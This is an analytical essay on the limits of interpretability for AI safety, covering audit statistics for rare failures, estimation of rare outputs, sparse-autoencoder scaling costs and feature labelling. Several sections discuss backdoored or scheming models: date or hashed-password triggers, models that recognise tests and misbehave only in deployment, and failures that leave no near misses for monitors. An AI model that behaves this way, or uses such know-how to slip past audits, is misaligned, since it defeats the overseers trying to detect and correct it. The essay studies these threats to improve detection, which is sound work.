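*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) explained why Nanda's team had stopped pursuing complete understanding and would concentrate on work it could test on current models. Writing in a personal capacity the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the GPT-4 study, defended the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

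Gao compares interpretability to debugging software. Print statements slowly give a programmer a patchy picture of what a program does, while a debugger lets the programmer inspect it directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding could likewise reveal wrong assumptions about a model when behaviour alone can't show whether it is scheming. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it, while those who only know that it has worked so far may get no warning.

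Gao also thinks the field has ways to measure progress. He proposes, as one test, replacing each feature's real strength with the strength its written explanation predicts, then checking whether the model still performs well. This would expose the hidden signal in the "Texas" example, because an explanation that mentions only Texas would predict the same strength in both conversations. Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. He sees this as room for improvement and wants the field to value rigour much more.

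Gao's evidence of progress is a comparison with a 2022 study that explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and ignored the neuron layers between them. His team has since trained models whose parts have very few connections, and can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. These explanations also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers disable everything outside the circuit by replacing its activations with their averages over the whole training distribution, not just over the task.

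The comparison is less favourable than it appears, because the 2022 study explained an existing model while Gao's team built new ones to be easier to understand. Gao acknowledges this, and also that randomly chosen parts of the new models are much harder to interpret than the circuits his team selected. He hopes researchers could eventually make an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and use it to learn how to do the same for GPT-2, but he concedes that full understanding may not be possible. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, describes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has interpreted, so size isn't the only difficulty.

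A critic replying to Gao argues that the goal is impossible for any person, because models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone could keep in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't help much, because a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. A good but imperfect answer is more realistic but still difficult. When researchers disable one component, others may take over its function (self-repair), so an important component can look unimportant. The critic also asks how ambitious interpretability would differ from pragmatic interpretability if imperfect answers were enough.

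That argument is strong against complete understanding by one person, but weaker against Gao's research programme. Researchers could learn a great deal about networks without completing any explanation, and the critic also wants most of this work to continue. In another reply, the suggestion falls between the two positions: researchers might find good explanations for many separate regions of a model's inputs, but none that covers them all. They could then trust the model only on inputs they knew were in an explained region.

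### Which safety claims need a complete explanation

None of the claims about incomplete explanations depends on a capability jump. By the four-case test, the present gap is pace-independent, because researchers would still lack a nearly complete explanation of any frontier model if progress stopped today. The claim that they couldn't close the gap even with unlimited time is uncertain, because it rests on an extrapolation from small models and on the limits of a single human mind, which teams and AI assistants might partly overcome. The more modest claim that they won't close it in time is rate-dependent, and Gao's hope for an interpretable GPT-1 suggests how much work remains.

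Small steps between models might help a little, because researchers could focus on explaining what changed. But whatever they hadn't explained in the first model could remain in all its successors. They would need some other reason to trust the unexplained part, such as a long record of safe use.

How much this matters depends on what developers want to claim:

| Safety claim | What researchers have to explain |
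|---|---|
| The model has no mechanism for deceiving its operators | Nearly everything it computes |
| The model will never help to build a weapon, whatever the input | Nearly everything, including how unexplained parts could combine |
| The model gave this particular answer for this reason | One computation, well enough to rule out other important causes |
| The model has a hidden backdoor | The backdoor |
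| This probe's alarm makes a lie more likely | Nothing more, if they have measured the probe's error rates |

The objection therefore defeats the strong claim that interpretability can show that a model is safe, at least with present tools. It hardly affects an audit that finds a real flaw, since researchers can confirm the flaw by changing the mechanism and checking whether the behaviour changes. A probe can also still be useful if it works on conversations like those researchers tested it on.

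Developers can also make some negative claims easier to check by narrowing them. For example, they might report that none of their known deception features activated in a million real conversations. They could check this without explaining the rest of the model, but the check would not detect deception that uses features they haven't found.

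## Rare behaviours

A check on a million conversations would probably miss something that a model does once in ten million. Most interpretability tools share this weakness. Researchers fit an SAE or a probe to the activations a model produces on a sample of text, then judge the result by an average over that sample. If nothing in the sample triggers a mechanism, the activations give little sign of it, and if only a few passages trigger it, it hardly affects the average.

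Developers also train the models themselves to minimise average loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this leaves a model prone to very bad outputs on a small subset of inputs. Training therefore does least to correct the behaviours that tools are worst at detecting.

### How little a clean audit rules out

Suppose one prompt in 10 million triggers a dangerous behaviour, and auditors test a million prompts like those that users will send. The chance that they see nothing is

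(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90.

If a behaviour occurs about once in 10 million prompts, it will appear about 100 times when the model answers a billion. Auditors would need to test about 30 million prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. A million prompts without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. For this reason, Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that developers never saw in testing to become prominent after release.

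The rule also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) addresses this by simulating a new model's deployment before its release, which gave informative estimates of how often the model later misbehaved. But realistic prompts don't change the arithmetic, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such simulations have limited statistical resolution for infrequent behaviours.

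Even a single prompt can have rare outcomes, because a language model's output is normally partly random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama 3.1 8B always produced the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

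An AI judge classified answers as harmful or not, and with so many answers per request, even rare errors could matter. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer. But the same would have happened with Olmo, so if the judge's error rate is the same for every model, its errors can explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

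### Concept frequency and dictionary size

An average loss can hide a rare mechanism, just as a small audit can. Suppose a mechanism changes a model's loss by 1 nat on one token in a million. On that token, the probability the model gives to the correct answer changes by a factor of about 2.7, but the average loss changes by only 0.000001 nats. If an SAE's reconstruction error adds 0.1 nats to the average loss, that is 100,000 times as large, so nobody could tell from the average loss whether the SAE had captured the mechanism.

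Training also puts little pressure on an SAE to represent rare concepts. The SAE has a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce its average error most. A feature needed on one token in 10 million reduces that error 10,000 times less than an equally strong feature needed on one token in a thousand.

Anthropic's researchers measured this effect in 2024, when they trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. For concepts such as chemical elements and cities, they compared how often each one appeared in the data with whether a dictionary had a feature for it. A dictionary was more likely than not to have one if the concept's frequency was above roughly 1 divided by the number of live features (those that ever activate). The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, so its threshold was around one in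 12 million. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. The reconstruction may still have captured the missing boroughs, because several broader features can represent a concept together. But an auditor reading the dictionary would find no feature for them.

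Later dictionaries used more of their capacity, but the limit remained. About two-thirds of the features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, compared with 7 per cent in Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, which had more live features at half the size. Other researchers have trained SAEs on text about one subject, where that subject's concepts are more frequent. If a concept is 1,000 times as common in that text, the same rule suggests that a dictionary a thousandth of the size would include it. This could help an auditor who is worried about chemical weapons, but auditors can't collect text for a trigger they haven't thought of.

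### The edge-case argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that rare cases are a problem for explanation itself, however large the sample. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said similarly that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

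A short explanation must therefore leave something out. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it omits the long tail of edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often arise. They also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that explaining something leads people to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

Two of their examples show this. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model used for one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components performed worse, so the explanation was only partial. Both models are old, but a newer model wouldn't make an explanation fitted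 to one sample any more reliable on another.

The argument is convincing about explanations of a whole model, but a rare behaviour can still be simple. For example, a model might insert a security flaw if the prompt says that the year is 2031. A summary of the model would omit this behaviour, but an auditor who found the mechanism could describe it in one sentence. The difficulty is finding it. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers usually derive these patterns from examples of the behaviour, so with this method they also need to have seen it first.

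### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Auditors can use importance sampling to estimate how often a rare failure occurs without waiting for it to turn up by chance. They draw prompts or answers from a distribution that makes failures much more common, then give each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose 1 in 10 million ordinary prompts causes a failure, and auditors can generate the failing prompts a million times as often. They would see about 100 failures in 1,000 prompts. Counting each as a millionth of a failure gives an estimate of 1 in 10 million.

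To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers, Angell and colleagues steered a model towards them, sampled from it, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed 500 samples for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This is useful pragmatic interpretability because it doesn't require working out how the model decides to refuse. However, each estimate applies to a single prompt, and even innocent rewordings could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. The researchers also needed examples of harmful answers to find the steering direction.

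Failures that depend on a rare prompt are a separate problem. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using models with one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words, they tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token. They picked tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

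One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token, and another used the model's internals. The better of the two methods in the second group split the model's final activation into two parts, one along a direction that favoured the token and one containing everything else. It assumed the parts varied independently and combined each run's first part with every run's second part.

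Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual. The first part is unusual in 1 run in 10,000 and the second in 1 run in 1,000. If the parts are independent, both are unusual in 1 run in 10 million, so 65,536 runs would probably include no such case. But those runs would contain, on average, about 6.6 unusual first parts and 66 unusual second parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial pairs, and the token appears in roughly 430 of them, which is the correct rate of 1 in 10 million.

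Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's tests. This recombination method came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in model internals because a search for inputs that produce a given output can fail completely. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled number designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen result. A search would find nothing, but treating the outputs as random would give a good estimate of each one's probability.

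Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often produced no suitable input and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by fitting a correction to the true probabilities, which real auditors wouldn't know. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because its two parts were uncorrelated but not independent.

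Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages: it simulates activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates more like them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of seven stages, the estimate is 0.1⁷, or 1 in 10 million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it erred toward overestimates, so someone auditing for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

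These tests still measure whether a tiny model outputs one chosen token. Forming and carrying out a harmful plan takes many tokens, and auditors would have to formally specify both the inputs and the failure before they could estimate anything.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Even if no test prompt causes a failure, some may come close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They convert this probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and find that among the highest scores,

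log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the single worst prompt has one of 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then halves the exponent:

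| Number of prompts | Worst elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Even if no answer in the test was harmful, the developers would know that a large deployment would probably include a prompt that often produces harmful answers.

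Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34 per cent of the time across all settings, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. They tested models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and assumed that prompts in both came from the same distribution.

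Even under that assumption, the method can fail if a small test happens to include no prompts of some rare and dangerous kind. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum also argue that if a model's scores on common and rare inputs are only weakly related, nobody who sees only the common inputs can predict the scores on rare ones.

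Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that a forecast from a small set of inputs correctly predicts the worst scores in a larger one. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. But the larger set has to include the rare inputs, or the training has no errors on them to correct. A backdoor is especially difficult to forecast because it may produce no near misses. The elicitation probability could be practically zero without the trigger and close to 1 with it. A probe's score might measure risk better than the model's output in some cases, but only if the mechanism is partly active before the behaviour appears.

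### Looking for dormant mechanisms in the weights

A model's weights contain its mechanisms even when no input is using them. If a model will insert security flaws in 2031, whatever makes it do so is already in the weights. Weight-based decomposition tries to split those weights into separate mechanisms. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a method that writes the weights W as a sum of components,

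W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ,

while trying to make each component simple and to use as few of them as possible on any one input. It recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, and a successor later that year was more stable and worked on slightly larger ones.

The components must add up to the original weights, so together they must include any dormant mechanism, whereas an SAE can omit it without penalty. The mechanism might still not be recognisable. These methods run the network on sampled inputs to determine which components it needs, so if no sample triggers the mechanism, training doesn't favour giving it its own component. It may end up mixed with other weights that the samples don't use. Auditors could at least identify the components that no sample needed and examine or delete them.

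ARC has tried to estimate behaviour from the weights without running any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with a mathematical description of the possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The method tracks the neurons' averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and more complicated relationships among larger groups. In one test on four-layer networks, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost always have included no instance of the event.

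This is impressive, but the networks had random weights and no attention layers. A hidden mechanism is structure that training has put into the weights, and random networks have no such structure. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. They think they would probably need a record of the training to find the structure. With eight hidden layers, their most detailed calculations were already less accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

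Even a perfect estimate of a behaviour's probability might give false reassurance if someone can choose the input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a password with a particular SHA-256 hash. The probability is practically zero for ordinary prompts, and no search would find the password, but whoever planted the backdoor can use it at any time. A decomposition that isolated the step checking the hash would expose the backdoor even if nobody discovered the password.

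### Whether the first failure is a warning

The objection from rare behaviours is pace-independent by the four-case test. Even if nobody ever trained another model, a million-prompt audit would still miss most behaviours that occur once in 10 million prompts. Rapid progress makes the problem worse because it leaves less time for larger audits and dictionaries. Suppose a model answers 10 million prompts a day without a failure. After a year, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 in 1.2 billion. If a successor replaces it after 60 days, the limit is only about 1 in 200 million, and the evidence applies to the new model only to the extent that the two work alike. A capability jump would make the evidence apply even less, but the objection holds without one.

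One version is level-dependent. A model that can recognise tests might misbehave only in real use, so the rule of three doesn't apply, however many tests it passes. Wu and Hilton suggest defining an input distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter after release, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on it. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident.

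Gradual deployment can reveal rare failures early enough to prevent most later ones. If a model fails on average once in 10 million uses, a release limited to 10 million uses has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, and a release limited to 100 million is almost certain to produce one. If developers notice the first failure and fix its cause after about 10 million uses, they prevent about 99 of the 100 failures expected in a billion uses.

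That calculation assumes that failures happen one at a time. If the trigger is a date, every copy of the model could fail on the same day after years of clean results. The calculation also assumes that people can recover from the first failure. If one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic and the rest are minor but noticeable, the first has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic. But if the model acts only when it expects to succeed, as Yudkowsky fears, there may be no minor failures.

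Near misses could provide an even earlier warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would suit failures that gradually become more likely. A backdoor, or a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave, might give no such warning. Developers deploying gradually would then have nothing to react to unless they had already found the mechanism inside the network.

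## The cost of interpreting larger models

Searching a model for mechanisms that no test has triggered takes compute and people's time. A common objection is that the cost of interpretability grows faster than model size, so developers will eventually be unable to afford it. That cost has three parts, which grow for different reasons. Developers need compute to build the tools, for example to train an SAE, which they do once per model. They need more compute to run the tools on each piece of text they examine. And people have to read the results.

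### Growing faster than the model

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. If developers increase the data in proportion to the parameters, training compute grows as N². Interpretation can then grow faster than the model and still become a smaller part of the developer's bill. The table sets every cost at 1 for today's model:

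| Parameters | Training cost | Interpretation cost, growing as N^1.5 | Its share of training cost | Interpretation cost, growing as N^2.5 | Its share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 0.32 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 |

The work of interpretation grows faster than model size at both rates, but it becomes a heavier burden only at N^2.5. The critic therefore has to show that the exponent is above 2, not just above 1.

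The current cost of interpretation relative to training matters as well. If interpretation costs 1 per cent as much as training today, and its cost grows as N^2.5, it will reach 10 per cent of the training cost for a model a hundred times larger, which a worried developer could pay. If it starts at 100 times the cost of training and grows only as N^1.5, interpreting the larger model would still cost ten times as much as training it.

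The N² rule doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters each token uses, so a developer can make the total ten times larger and train on the same text with about the same compute. If the number of features depends on the total, interpretation at N^1.5 still takes 32 times more compute, and its ratio to training compute rises 32-fold instead of falling to a third. It isn't clear which of the two parameter counts determines how many features a model has.

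Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, departs from the rule in the opposite direction because it uses compute without adding parameters. A developer who spends as much on this practice as on all other training doubles the training cost, which halves interpretation's share if its cost depends only on N. But practice may also teach the model new strategies that researchers then have to explain, so the actual saving could be smaller.

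### How many features a larger model needs

For SAEs, the exponent depends mostly on how the number of features grows. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on increasingly large models with GPT-4's design, always allowing 32 active features per token. For larger models, SAEs needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly.

When error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows, reducing it can take far more features. If the error is proportional to n^(−α) for a dictionary of n features, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applied SAEs to numerical representations of scientific abstracts, found values of α between 0.12 and 0.18. Halving the error takes 47 times as many features at 0.18 and more than 320 times as many at 0.12. If the error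 levels off above zero, as Gao and colleagues suspect, no number of features will bring it below that level.

Gao and colleagues' discussion of model size gives no formula for how the number of features grows with N, but we can estimate how fast it would have to grow for SAEs to become a heavier burden. The computation for each training token is proportional to n × d, where d is the number of values in an activation. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE grew as about n^0.65. Suppose also that models get deeper and wider in the same proportion, so that d and the number of layers each grow as N^(1/3), and that researchers train an SAE for every layer. The total cost is then proportional to

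N^(2/3) × n^1.65.

The cost grows as about N^1.5 if the number of features grows as N^0.5, and as about N^2.5 if the number of features grows as N^1.1. The break-even point is near N^0.8, where a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.4 times as many features.

Neither side can rely much on this threshold. Gao and colleagues point out that the 0.65 rule must eventually fail, because each feature would otherwise learn from less and less data. If the tokens had to grow in proportion to the features, break-even would fall to 4.6 times as many features. But they also suggest using the mixture-of-experts design in the SAE itself, which would greatly reduce the compute needed for very large dictionaries.

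Nobody knows how many features a complete dictionary would contain. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping a frontier model may take billions or trillions. By the same rule, going from the 16 million features in GPT-4's dictionary to a billion would take about 900 times the compute for a single layer, and a trillion would take about 80 million times.

In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic estimated that finding a full set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet with the methods of the time would take vastly more compute than training the model had. This is the best evidence for the objection, and it comes from a company that strongly supports interpretability. The gap is so large that even if the compute needed for interpretation grew more slowly than training compute, finding a full set of features would remain impractical for a long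 time. The estimate doesn't apply to an auditor who needs features for only a few dangerous concepts.

### What Gemma Scope 2 required

Actual compute use has been much lower, because nobody has tried to find every feature. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that training the original Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, used about 15 per cent of the compute that trained Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate the labels Gemma 2 9B learned from. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

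Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters for the tools. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, each with a base and a chat version, and these ten models have about 89 billion parameters in total. The tools therefore have more than eleven times as many parameters as the models.

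That ratio overstates what one audit would need, since the release includes several versions of most tools. But it also leaves out a drop in coverage. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for the release, reports that the SAEs for the largest model come in the same sizes as those for the smallest, from about 16,000 features to about a million. The largest model has 100 times as many parameters. If larger models need more features, these SAEs probably describe it less completely, and the team's costs are a poor guide to what equal coverage would cost.

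Tools that follow a computation across layers need even more computing resources. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of tool behind the Dallas graph, a feature found at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. A 20-layer model has 210 such pairs of layers, and a 60-layer model has 1,830. The computation would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, but McDougall and colleagues made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by using code that skips inactive features. The number of transcoder parameters still grows with the square, and they had to split these parameters across many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes, 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Better engineering can clearly slow the growth in computation, but it hasn't yet made this tool available for the larger models.

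### Running the tools

An SAE compares each activation with every entry in its dictionary. If activations contain 10,000 values, a dictionary of 16 million features takes 160 billion multiplications per token, about as many as running a language model with 160 billion parameters. Rebuilding the activation takes far less computation because few features are active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the study of Claude 3 Sonnet that produced the 34-million-feature dictionary, reports an average of under 300 active features per token. Rebuilding the activation from that many features would add only about 3 million multiplications in this example.

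Checking every conversation with such an SAE at one layer could therefore double the computation needed to run a large model. A probe on the same activations needs only 10,000 multiplications. Developers could still use the SAE on a small sample of conversations, but the sample could miss rare behaviours.

Researchers already limit the computation they use to trace circuits. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that this computation can become very large, especially for bigger models, and suggests using dictionaries of 16,000 features instead of 262,000. Researchers studying the largest models may therefore have to accept the least detailed descriptions.

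### Whether finding circuits is intractable

After listing a model's components, researchers still need to find out which ones work together. A set of 45 components has about 35 trillion subsets, and each extra component doubles that number. Nobody can test every subset of a large model's components, so a practical method needs a shortcut.

Complexity theory gives good reason to think that no shortcut works on every network. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as a logical "and". A neuron that computes 1 − a acts as "not". With enough such neurons, a network can represent any logical formula. A method that could always decide whether some input activates a given neuron could therefore always decide whether a given formula can be made true. Every known method for that problem takes exponentially long on some formulas.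 In 2025 Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of circuit discovery are also intractable in general.

These results are about the hardest possible networks. Training may rarely produce such networks, just as large formulas from chip design are often easy to solve. The successful tests of the Dallas graph show that some circuits in trained models can be found. Worst-case hardness matters more if someone deliberately hides a mechanism, like the backdoor that activates only for a password with a particular hash. We can't use it to predict how quickly the work of finding ordinary circuits grows with model size.

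*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that researchers usually make the search manageable by assuming each component performs exactly one operation. This lets them study large language models, but they generally can't discover a circuit for an algorithm they haven't specified in advance. Different methods can also produce different circuits for the same behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which would at least clarify what a proposed circuit does and doesn't establish.

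### Months of work on one circuit

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), the main difficulty was the amount of human attention the analysis required. The paper examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it selects the letter of the correct answer once it has identified that answer. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent when it had to choose a letter, barely above guessing, while the larger model scored 68 per cent. A larger model can therefore have new behaviours to explain as well as more parameters.

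The computational part scaled well. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one block of neurons, or 5,200 components in all. Lieberum and colleagues could calculate in parallel how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Forty-five components supplied 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced those components' activations with ones from another question, the model mostly chose that question's correct letter.

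Explaining what the components did was much harder. Some heads attended to the correct letter and copied it, apparently using a feature for an item's position in a list. But when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the simplified version of this mechanism recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work "very labor intensive", and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt whether the approach is practical for large models because the work took months.

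If each behaviour took six person-months, explaining 1,000 of them would take 500 person-years. Attribution graphs have since automated much of the search for components, but interpreting a graph still takes manual work. The Chinchilla study is therefore out of date on how long the search takes, but still relevant to how hard the results are to interpret.

### Reading 34 million features

Reading all 34 million features in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary at one minute each would take about 283 person-years, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. Only about 12 million of those features were live, and reading just those would take 100 person-years.

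A large company could afford that. At $50 an hour, the work would cost $10 million, and 1,000 people could finish it in about five weeks. But it would cover only one layer of one model, and a billion features would take more than 8,000 person-years.

One minute is also optimistic. Gao and colleagues found that many GPT-4 features had no single clear meaning when judged by random examples of their activations. Labelling might also have to start again with each new dictionary. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader looked for 22 safety-related features from the million-feature dictionary in the largest one and found only seven in some form. This is one person's informal matching, but it suggests that labels don't automatically carry over even when the model stays the same.

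### Letting language models write the labels

Language models can do much of this reading. Typically, one model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. A second model uses the label to predict which other passages will activate the feature, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. In a related task, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well passages matched a feature's proposed meaning.

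Writing labels could be fairly cheap. At an assumed price of one cent per label, labelling 12 million features would cost $120,000 and a billion would cost $10 million. Checking the labels is harder, because a good label needs both high recall (the share of the feature's activations that the label predicts) and high precision (the share of the label's predictions that are correct).

Precision is especially expensive to measure for rare features. Suppose a feature activates on one token in a million, but its label makes the second model also predict it on one unrelated token in 10,000. There would be about 100 false predictions for every real activation, so precision would be no more than 1 per cent. Yet a check of 1,000 random tokens would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no false predictions. Gao and colleagues considered measuring precision with GPT-4 as the predictor extremely expensive.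 They also warned that overly broad labels are a more serious problem in larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper method that describes a feature by short word patterns with gaps. For one feature, the description had 97 per cent precision and 56 per cent recall. For another, both figures were about 5 per cent. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used GPT-4o to write labels and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to test them. It tested each label on three abstracts that activated the feature and three that didn't, instead of five of each, to save money.

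These labelling models date from 2024, and the best 2026 models are much more capable, so labels have probably improved. But even a labelling model that made no mistakes would need to see more text to check a label for a rarer feature. The total cost of accurate labels could therefore grow faster than the number of features, even if each label keeps getting cheaper to write.

### What slower growth would change

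The high cost of a complete dictionary is pace-independent under the four-case test, because it applies to models that already exist. It is also one of the easier obstacles to overcome if progress stops, because a developer could spread the cost over many years and would have to pay it only once.

The claim that interpretation will take up a growing share of the budget depends on how large models get, not how fast they grow. If the cost of interpretation really grows faster than N², it becomes unaffordable beyond some model size, however slowly developers reach that size. Cheaper chips wouldn't change the share, because they make training cheaper too. More efficient interpretation methods would reduce it, and slow growth gives researchers more time to invent them.

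Whether people can finish reading one model's features before the next model arrives depends on how often developers release models. A team of 100 people would need a year to read the 12 million active features in Anthropic's dictionary. If a developer released a model with a dictionary of that size every two years, the team would finish with a year to spare. If it released one every two months, the team would get through only a sixth of each dictionary before the next arrived. The developer could hire six times as many readers, but training them would also take time.

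Small steps can even increase the total effort that interpretation takes. Interpreting six models of nearly the same size takes about six times as much effort as interpreting one, unless researchers can reuse most of their work. A capability jump would suddenly increase the effort required only if it came from a much larger model. If it came from better training at the same size, researchers might have far more to worry about, but estimates of effort based on model size would not change.

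## Detection without repair, training against the detector, and cheaper methods

A developer could use affordable, accurate interpretability tools to discover that its new model was plotting against it, and still not know what to do next. In item 26 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that discovering that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill everyone wouldn't enable researchers to build a stronger AI that wasn't. He adds that if DeepMind refused to run the dangerous system, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world two years later.

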